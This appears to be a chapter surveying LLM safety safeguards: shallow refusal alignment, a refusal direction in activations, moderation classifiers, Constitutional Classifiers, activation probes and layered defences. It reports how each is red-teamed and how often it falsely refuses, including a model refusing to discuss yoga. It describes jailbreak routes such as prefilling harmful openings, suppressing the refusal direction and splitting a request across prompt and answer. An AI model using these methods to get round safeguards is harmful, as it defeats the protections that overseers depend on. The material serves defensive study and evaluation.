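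More capable models can be easier to circumvent. When Wei and colleagues disguised requests in a text encoding, the attack worked on 34% of them with GPT-4 but only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand the question. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other attacks still worked on it, and it refused a harmless request in the same role-play framing. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

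The evidence for both explanations is indirect because the researchers couldn't examine the training of these closed models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treated this account as a leading hypothesis but still described the causes as insufficiently understood.

Deliberative alignment partly addresses the problem of gaps. A policy written in ordinary language applies to a request in any form, as long as the model interprets the request correctly. Greater model capability therefore helps the defender as well as the attacker. In an example OpenAI published, o1 decoded a disguised request in its chain of thought, identified the attempt to trick it and refused.

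Another response is to train the model on a wider range of jailbreaks, generated by automated attackers. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra's resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks by taking half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker it hadn't used in training. For tests in longer conversations, it used attackers that were quite different from the training ones and could adapt to the model's answers. OpenAI reports that the model resisted attacks better than earlier models in both kinds of test, with its production classifiers switched off. With a similar approach to prompt injection, the defence's average success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on attacks planted in outside content. Testing on unfamiliar attacks gives better evidence than testing on familiar ones, but OpenAI built the unfamiliar attackers too, and an outsider may think of something that none of them tried.

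### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Qi and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. They found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On the 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock refusal phrases, and Google's Gemma-7B began 96.7% with a single phrase.

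These phrases alone can prevent most harmful answers. When the researchers started the answers of base models, which had no safety training, with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining don't usually go on to help. Safety training can therefore look successful even if it does little more than make such an opening likely.

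The researchers then measured how far the trained models differed from the base models at each position in a harmful answer. The divergence was the same kind of quantity that β penalises in RLHF, and most of it fell on the first few tokens. Further into the answer, the two versions behaved much more alike. The probability of a whole harmful answer h is the product of the probability of its first token and the probability of the rest:

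π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can push this product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. The second can stay high, and it matters if an answer gets past its first word. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully on 42.1% of requests when five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and on 57.0% when 40 tokens were.

Ordinary training gives the model little incentive to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write demonstrations don't produce answers that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model only on answers it generates itself, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never generates the harmful openings it would need to recover from.

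Qi and colleagues tested a remedy by supplying the missing examples. They wrote 256 training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on these together with harmless material. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which the model failed before and after:

| Kind of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already begun harmfully, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
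| Answer already begun harmfully, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| The same, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied settings for random sampling, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| The same, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

In a general test of quality, the model did only slightly worse, winning 49.5% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%. The optimised attack remained the most effective of the three and still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests, which is far too many for a dangerous subject. So part of the weakness must come from something other than the opening words.

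More recent work gets a similar effect by changing the order of training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares safety training in stages with standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper measures how strongly each method suppresses the tokens of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 across three models with staged training, compared with 3.3 with standard DPO. The models trained in stages also better resisted attacks on the opening of an answer.

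A deployer can act on this finding without retraining the model, by keeping two controls from its users. Some developers' interfaces let the calling program write the beginning of the model's answer or change how it samples words. Both features have legitimate uses, but an app that passes them on to its users lets them bypass the part of the answer where refusals may be strongest. The concentration on early tokens also helps explain why fine-tuning can remove refusals so quickly.

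### Refusal as a direction inside the model

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, on harmful and harmless instructions. In each model they found one direction, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in those numbers, that largely controlled refusal.

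Arditi and colleagues tested whether this pattern causes refusals by suppressing it and by adding it. With the pattern suppressed, the models answered many of 100 harmful requests that they had almost always refused before. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. They also found that one type of prompt attack works partly by weakening the same pattern, so the finding is relevant to closed models too, even though users can't access their internals.

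Anyone who can change an open-weight model's internal activity can largely switch off its refusals while leaving its other abilities almost intact. A deployer that runs such a model on its own servers can keep users away from the internals, but it can't rely on trained refusals to stop someone who has downloaded a copy.

Later work suggests that a single direction does not account for all refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 categories of refusal and related behaviour in three models. The reasons for refusing included safety, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. They compared the directions for different categories on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Pairs typically scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and some scored close to 0. Suppressing the safety direction removed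 most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in several other categories.

The refusals that survived do little to help a defender, because they were mostly about missing information or missing abilities, and suppressing a direction built from all 11 categories weakened refusals of every kind. Whichever direction the researchers amplified, the models refused more of the harmful requests but also more of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how a refusal sounded. A developer therefore can't make a model safer by amplifying one of these directions unless it can do so selectively.

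*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the harmfulness signal remains, in which case the failure occurs after the model has detected the harm.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) builds a defence on a similar observation. It inserts the formatting marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into a partly written answer and reads the model's internal activity at that point. Activity at the marker separated harmful from harmless content more clearly as the answer grew longer, while activity at the last ordinary word was a much weaker guide. Ordinary refusals are vulnerable at the start of an answer, but this check doesn't depend on how the answer began. It requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer can run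 it on a closed model.

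## Content moderation classifiers: how they are built, tuned and tested

Because a classifier is separate from the model it protects, a developer can retrain it or make it stricter without changing the main model, and a deployer can add one to a model it cannot retrain. But a classifier makes its own mistakes, which depend on the policy it enforces, the examples it learned from and the score at which it blocks content.

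### From a written policy to a score

A policy has to define harmful content precisely enough that two people labelling the same text usually agree. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service. The policy covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate labels for some of the most severe cases. It also lists acceptable content, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it. When instructions were vague, labellers relied on their own judgement, and their inconsistent labels gave the model conflicting examples to learn from. The team therefore held regular sessions to settle borderline cases and clarify the wording.

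Harmful examples are hard to find. In a sample of real prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. To find more, OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine which texts people label next. The team selected some texts at random, some with high scores and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This found as many as 22 times more harmful examples than random sampling.

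Language models can write the training examples that are still missing. An early version of OpenAI's classifier confidently scored the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful. The team added 69,000 synthetic examples in which the same insulting sentence was about either a group of people or an object, so that neither the group's name nor the insult was enough by itself to make a sentence count as hateful. The classifier's average score for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1. But the classifier got worse when the team added twice as much unchecked synthetic text as it had labelled data.

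Training then adjusts the model until its scores match the labels. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) show a simple way to get a score from a language model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and answers. The classifier writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories that the text violates. The score is the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first word. If the score is 0.7, a system with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the text, while one with a threshold of 0.8 lets it through.

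### Classifiers with fixed categories

OpenAI's moderation models and the Llama Guard series learn a set of categories in training. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's documentation for a later version, lists 14 categories, including violent crimes, defamation and false information about voting. Microsoft's main filter has four (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), each with four levels of severity. A scam letter would normally fall outside Microsoft's categories, so a deployer worried about fraud would need another safeguard.

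Llama Guard's categories are part of its prompt, so a deployer can substitute others, with some success. During training, Inan and colleagues removed categories at random so that the model would learn to judge only by the ones in the prompt. On OpenAI's test set, the original Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with OpenAI's plus a few examples of each, on the same scale as before. OpenAI's own classifier scored 0.856. On Meta's test set of prompts, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.764 and Llama Guard 0.945. A classifier looks best on data labelled under its own policy, so a deployer should give less weight to any comparison that a developer ran on its own test set.

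Llama Guard 4 makes many mistakes even on Meta's own test set. The table gives its results for checking answers. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

| Content | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% |
| Text with one image | 41% | 9% | 38% |
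| Text with several images | 61% | 9% | 52% |

The classifier missed almost a third of harmful answers in English and more than half in the other languages, including Spanish, German and Hindi. Meta also warns that the classifier may lack the up-to-date facts needed for some categories, such as defamation and elections.

A deployer can run Llama Guard on prompts, on answers or on both. Checking prompts stops a harmful request early, but checking only the answer gives the main model a chance to respond to it safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts reduced violations more than checking answers did, but it also caused more refusals.

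### Models that read the policy at run time

Like a model trained with ordinary RLHF, a conventional classifier has to infer the rules from labelled examples, and someone has to retrain it if the rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight reasoning models that instead take a written policy together with the content to judge, and return a verdict and the reasoning behind it. A gaming forum could write a rule against posts about cheating and revise it the same afternoon without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces ready-made policies for younger users, written as prompts for these models.

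OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, a similar internal tool at the company, and with general-purpose models. ToxicChat is a public test set built from real questions to a chatbot. In the last column, each model received several policies at once and was scored correct only if its verdicts on all of them were right.

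| Model | F1, OpenAI's 2022 test set | F1, ToxicChat | Right on all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner | 82.8% | 81.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 79.8% | 81.0% | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 80.4% | 76.7% | 32.5% |

The smaller safeguard model did about as well as the larger one, so most deployers could probably start with it. However, when they had several policies to apply, both models got at least one verdict wrong more than half the time (last column). A deployer with many policies might get better results by checking each one separately, although this would cost more.

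OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard has two limits. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it, so a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. The models also take a lot of time and computing power to run on all content. OpenAI therefore runs Safety Reasoner only on what its fast classifiers select, and sometimes runs it in the background while the user carries on. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

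OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that aren't in the policy, so a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model applied the policy correctly. The report's language tests are of limited use to a deployer because they measured general knowledge in 14 languages rather than classification.

### Setting the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful content and blocks more harmless content. One way to choose is to decide first how many false refusals are tolerable. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this for a pair of Anthropic classifiers that block help with chemical weapons, one for prompts and one for answers. They set three limits:

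- at most 0.5 percentage points more false refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats
- at most 5% false refusals on single questions from WildChat
- at most 5 percentage points more on OR-Bench, a test made of harmless requests that look harmful

They then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within these limits. A deployer can do the same with its own traffic, as long as it measures the final error rates on data it didn't use to choose the thresholds.

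The balance can shift after release. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The model's biology safeguards changed in the other direction. When they flag a question, the system switches to a less capable model, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. A false refusal rate that a deployer measured in July would have been out of date by September.

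### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

The general rule is easiest to see in odds:

odds that a flagged exchange is harmful = (harmful ÷ harmless exchanges) × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

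Here the first factor is about 1 in 100,000 and the second is 0.95 ÷ 0.0005, or 1,900. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of harm by 1,900, but a flagged exchange is still almost certainly harmless. Even perfect recall would hardly change this, because it would add only five correct flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.05% to about 0.001%.

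How a deployer can act on a flag therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Blocking an answer automatically may be acceptable, because it would affect only one harmless exchange in 2,000. Banning or reporting people after a single flag would be wrong about 98% of the time. Having staff read all 5,095 flagged exchanges at two minutes each would take 170 hours. Several flags on the same account are stronger evidence than one, but weaker than they appear, because a toxicologist doing legitimate work will also trigger the classifier repeatedly.

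With a weaker classifier, the problem arises even when harm is much more common. Llama Guard 4's figures for English give a second factor of only about 6. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, the classifier would raise roughly 160 false flags for each correct one. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to judge than Meta's test set, so the real proportion of false flags should be lower, but a deployer would still want a second check after the classifier.

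### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their constitution is a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, written in ordinary language. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

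Sharma and colleagues used a model without refusal training to write questions and answers for every category on the list. They then translated and paraphrased these, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and added harmless text from contractors. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain. The allowed categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained on too few harmless chemistry questions will block too many of them.

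The system had one classifier for prompts and one for answers. After every token, the output classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore read an answer as the model wrote it, but the system couldn't take back what they had already seen.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours by a cautious estimate. They had to get answers to ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten. When Anthropic required the same level of detail as an unprotected model, no participant got answers to more than six, even across all their reports.

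Sharma and colleagues use this result to estimate the effect on a process with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The estimate assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, which real ones aren't. An attacker could also fill some gaps from other sources.

The prototype was far too strict to use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the red teaming showed only that very strict classifiers can resist attack. An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though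 it was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. People usually quote these figures for the improved version, but it was the prototype that withstood the 3,000 hours of red teaming.

In Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past all eight questions, on the sixth and seventh days. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and a second jailbreak was borderline. Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader immediately showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. The classifiers still clearly failed to keep out a determined group for seven days.

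Software errors can also make a good classifier ineffective. One report from the earlier prototype test appeared to show a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that a bug had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. A deployer should therefore test the whole finished product, including what users see after the classifier flags an answer.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

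The first system checked the prompt and the answer separately, so it missed meaning that was spread over both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could hide a request among innocent material or get an answer that looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the prompt.

This kind of evasion can lower the quality of the answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and to 49% with the other. The second attack left the model with roughly half of its advantage over guessing, and the researchers expect that attackers can find methods that reduce answer quality less, so a deployer shouldn't assume that a jailbroken model will be useless.

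Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, always in the context of the prompt. The existing input classifier did this well without special training, but the new setup took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours to find.

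### A cheap check before an expensive one

Running a strong classifier on all traffic is wasteful when nearly all of it is harmless. Anthropic's next version therefore began with a smaller classifier that cost about a third as much per exchange. It escalated roughly 10% of exchanges to the stronger one and let the rest through. The average cost per exchange was about 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43 times the cost of using the strong classifier alone. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the two-stage design reduced the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

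As with a block list in front of a classifier, false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable but misses are not. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal red teaming.

Participants in the reward programme found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against this version, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of their attacks got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The programme offered rewards of up to $35,000, yet its results alone would have been falsely reassuring.

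### Probes on the model's own activations

The cheapest classifier reuses the activations that the main model has already computed in each of its layers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

- ψ is the list of activations at the current token, from all layers.
- W is a list of weights, one for each activation, and W · ψ is the sum of the products.
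- b is a constant that the probe also learns.
- σ is the sigmoid function, as in the reward model's formula.
- p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

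A single token can have too much influence on a simple probe's output. Anthropic therefore averages the sum z = W · ψ + b over 16 tokens in training. As an invented example, suppose one harmless token has a z of 8 and each of the 15 tokens before it has a z of −3. The probe would give the harmless token alone a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average is (8 − 45) / 16, or about −2.3, which corresponds to a probability of only 9%. In live use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

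Training on whole exchanges causes another difficulty. Two answers can share a harmless introduction before one of them turns dangerous. The labels apply to the entire exchange, so ordinary training would teach the probe to give the shared introduction a 50% chance of harm. Anthropic instead weights the training error at each token by

w = exp(z̄ / τ) / (the sum of exp(z̄ / τ) over all tokens)

where z̄ is the averaged score and τ sets how uneven the weights are. With τ at 1, as Anthropic set it, a token that scores 4 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −2. The probe can then rate the introduction as harmless with almost no penalty, but it pays heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe let through fewer attacks than the small classifier and almost as few as the strong one. It also flagged more harmless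 scientific requests.

Combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because their mistakes overlapped less. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them. A separate classifier then scores these, and the system adds 0.55 times the probe's z to 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so a strongly negative score from the classifier can outweigh a moderate sign of harm from the probe.

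### How much better the new system is

The table shows Cunningham and colleagues' results for all four designs.

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
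| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The extra compute these classifiers need has fallen sharply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the final system's extra compute at roughly 1% if it were applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's figure of 87% suggests. That figure compares the final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025, which came from a different system and a different sample of traffic. Compared with the old design in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two-stage version refused even less. The 0.05% comes from a month of trial use on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It includes any correct flags, but if harmful exchanges are rare, nearly all of these refusals were false.

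The evidence suggests that the newer designs are more robust, but it is thin. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. Chance strongly affects counts this low. If the old and final designs were equally strong and each discovery were independent, a split at least as favourable to the final one would occur about one time in seven. For the exchange classifier, it would occur about one time in four. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which chance would produce less than one time in twenty, so reading both sides of the exchange probably helps. However, the test conditions differed, because the designs protected different models and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

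### Long inputs and attackers who adapt

Google also uses probes in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks, where harmful prompts closely resemble those that security staff write in their everyday work. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

One cause is averaging scores across the whole text. If 20 harmful tokens score 5 and 20,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is about −1, and the probe doesn't flag the text. Kramár and colleagues' new probes prevent this dilution by taking the highest score anywhere in the text, or the highest average over a short stretch of it. Training on long prompts gave similar results but raised training costs more than tenfold.

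Google's cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided those remaining cases, about 8% of the total, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

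The two companies differ on how well probes resist attack. Anthropic argues that attackers can manipulate a model's final output much more easily than its internal activations. Kramár and colleagues at Google report that their techniques didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. This may be partly because Google's probes checked only prompts, while Anthropic's also check the answer and are backed by a separate classifier. Neither company has published a test of its probes under the other's conditions. A deployer whose users upload long documents or codebases should ask for results on inputs of that length, especially since Anthropic's comparison of probes with other classifiers left out everything beyond 20,000 tokens.

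## Whether several layers protect better than one

None of the layers described so far stops every attack, so developers combine them in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The standard argument for this comes from accident research. In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason compared the defences of hospitals and power plants to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident usually happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up. In the homework app, if a request for a nerve agent gets past the input classifier, the model may still refuse it, and if the model answers, the output classifier may still catch the answer.

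Several layers protect better than one only if they fail on different inputs. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If all ten fail in exactly the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

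The holes in different layers are likely to overlap somewhat. Reason traced many long-lasting holes to what he called latent conditions, such as a mistaken decision by a designer or manager, and one such decision can make the same hole in several layers. For example, if a developer's policy doesn't mention fraud, the refusal training, classifiers and human reviewers that follow it will probably all let scam letters through.

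Programs written by independent teams don't necessarily fail independently. Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had written separately to the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training made similar mistakes on the hard parts of the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts this experiment and a newer one by Nogueira and colleagues, which used code from twelve AI models. In the newer experiment, combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

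Attackers make the problem worse. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, points out that this model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. Holes in a hospital's defences line up by chance, but someone attacking a chatbot searches for an input that gets through every layer.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose two layers check the same input and either can block it. A harmful input gets through only if both miss it, and the share that gets through is

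joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of harmful inputs that each layer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same inputs. The table gives the result for two layers that each miss 10%.

| Correlation | Both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
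|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.6, 6.4% of harmful inputs get through both layers, compared with 1% if the layers were independent. The second layer still catches over a third of what the first one misses, so it may well be worth having, but it would be a mistake to add it expecting a 1% miss rate and never measure the actual rate.

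Adding layers tends to increase false refusals, because a single layer is enough to block a legitimate request. If two layers each block 5% of legitimate requests independently, together they block 9.75%. With a correlation of 0.6 between their mistakes, they block 6.9%. Layers that fail on different inputs therefore protect better but tend to block more legitimate requests.

### Rules and AI judges

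Some pairs of layers do fail almost independently. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied the checks that run before an AI agent (a model that can operate other software) carries out an action such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, like the block lists described earlier, and four others were language models acting as judges. The test set contained 1,119 actions, and the checks should have blocked 560 of them.

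The patterns missed 13.4% of these harmful actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, close to the measured 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their failures were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. Patterns match text while judges interpret it, which may be why patterns and judges made so few of the same mistakes. Yang couldn't establish how much of the overlap between the two judges came from some actions being hard to judge, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62%.

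A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much it added to the stack. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the pattern layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses, but the layer caught no more of the actions that three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions by itself but caught a few that three judges had missed.

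These results come from a fixed set of actions, and nobody was trying to get past the checks. The pattern layer missed 52.9% of cases from an outside source, which the patterns weren't written for. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them, so a deployer can't count on the same independence under attack.

### Seven safeguards under attack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested layers against attackers that adapt. They put seven safeguards around two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and attacked them with 100 harmful requests from a public test set. The safeguards were a guard classifier that checked prompts and answers, two probes on the model's activations, two filters for unusual text, a system prompt that encouraged refusal, and a method that has the model answer several slightly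 altered copies of a prompt and uses the majority result. The results below are for Vicuna unless noted.

They separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Shared requests:** whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker writes a new prompt for each safeguard.
- **Shared prompts:** whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is what the formula describes.
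- **The assembled system:** how often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards together, which is what a deployer needs to know.

The safeguards weren't independent, but the experiment gives no reason to attribute this to similarities between them. For shared requests, the correlations between pairs of safeguards, leaving out the guard classifier, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguard, and the results of two such runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and this difference accounted for 71% of the average correlation.

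The guard classifier's correlations with the other safeguards were only 0.01 to 0.11, but these low values don't show that it complements them well. A layer that fails on 3% of requests can't have a correlation above about 0.1 with one that fails on 74%, even if the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

The test of shared prompts was misleading in a different way. Two safeguards had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 attack prompts. Two others blocked only 7 and 30 of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the thresholds of all four to block 1% of ordinary instructions, and at that setting the safeguards did almost nothing against this attack. Only a comparison with the unprotected model made this obvious.

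For the assembled system, the table shows the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Setup | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.74 |
| Best single safeguard other than the guard classifier | 0.65 |
| Six safeguards without the guard classifier, predicted from separate tests | 0.47 |
| The same six, attacked together | 0.57 |
| Guard classifier alone | 0.03 |
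| All seven, attacked together | 0.02 |

The six weaker safeguards together did better than the best of them alone, but by less than half as much as predicted. Adding all six to the guard classifier made no measurable difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of the weaker safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member.

They attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in whether each attack succeeds may explain much of it. The prediction counts a request as answered only if separate attacks on every safeguard all succeeded. By the formula, two attacks on the unprotected model that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67%. Combining separate tests would therefore show seven points of protection even if neither safeguard did anything, and the gaps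 for the four pairs were between seven and nine points. Whichever explanation is right, a deployer who combines separate results this way will probably overestimate the protection.

### A strong layer and a different attack

The guard classifier worked well against one kind of attack but barely against another. It cut the success rate of an automated search that recombined stock sentences from 0.74 to 0.03. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried an attack in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, and the classifier cut its success rate only from 0.22 to 0.19. The second attack had about a thirtieth of the first one's search budget, so extra effort can't explain why it got past the classifier more often. A deployer who saw only the first result would have far too much confidence in the classifier and might think it the only layer worth keeping.

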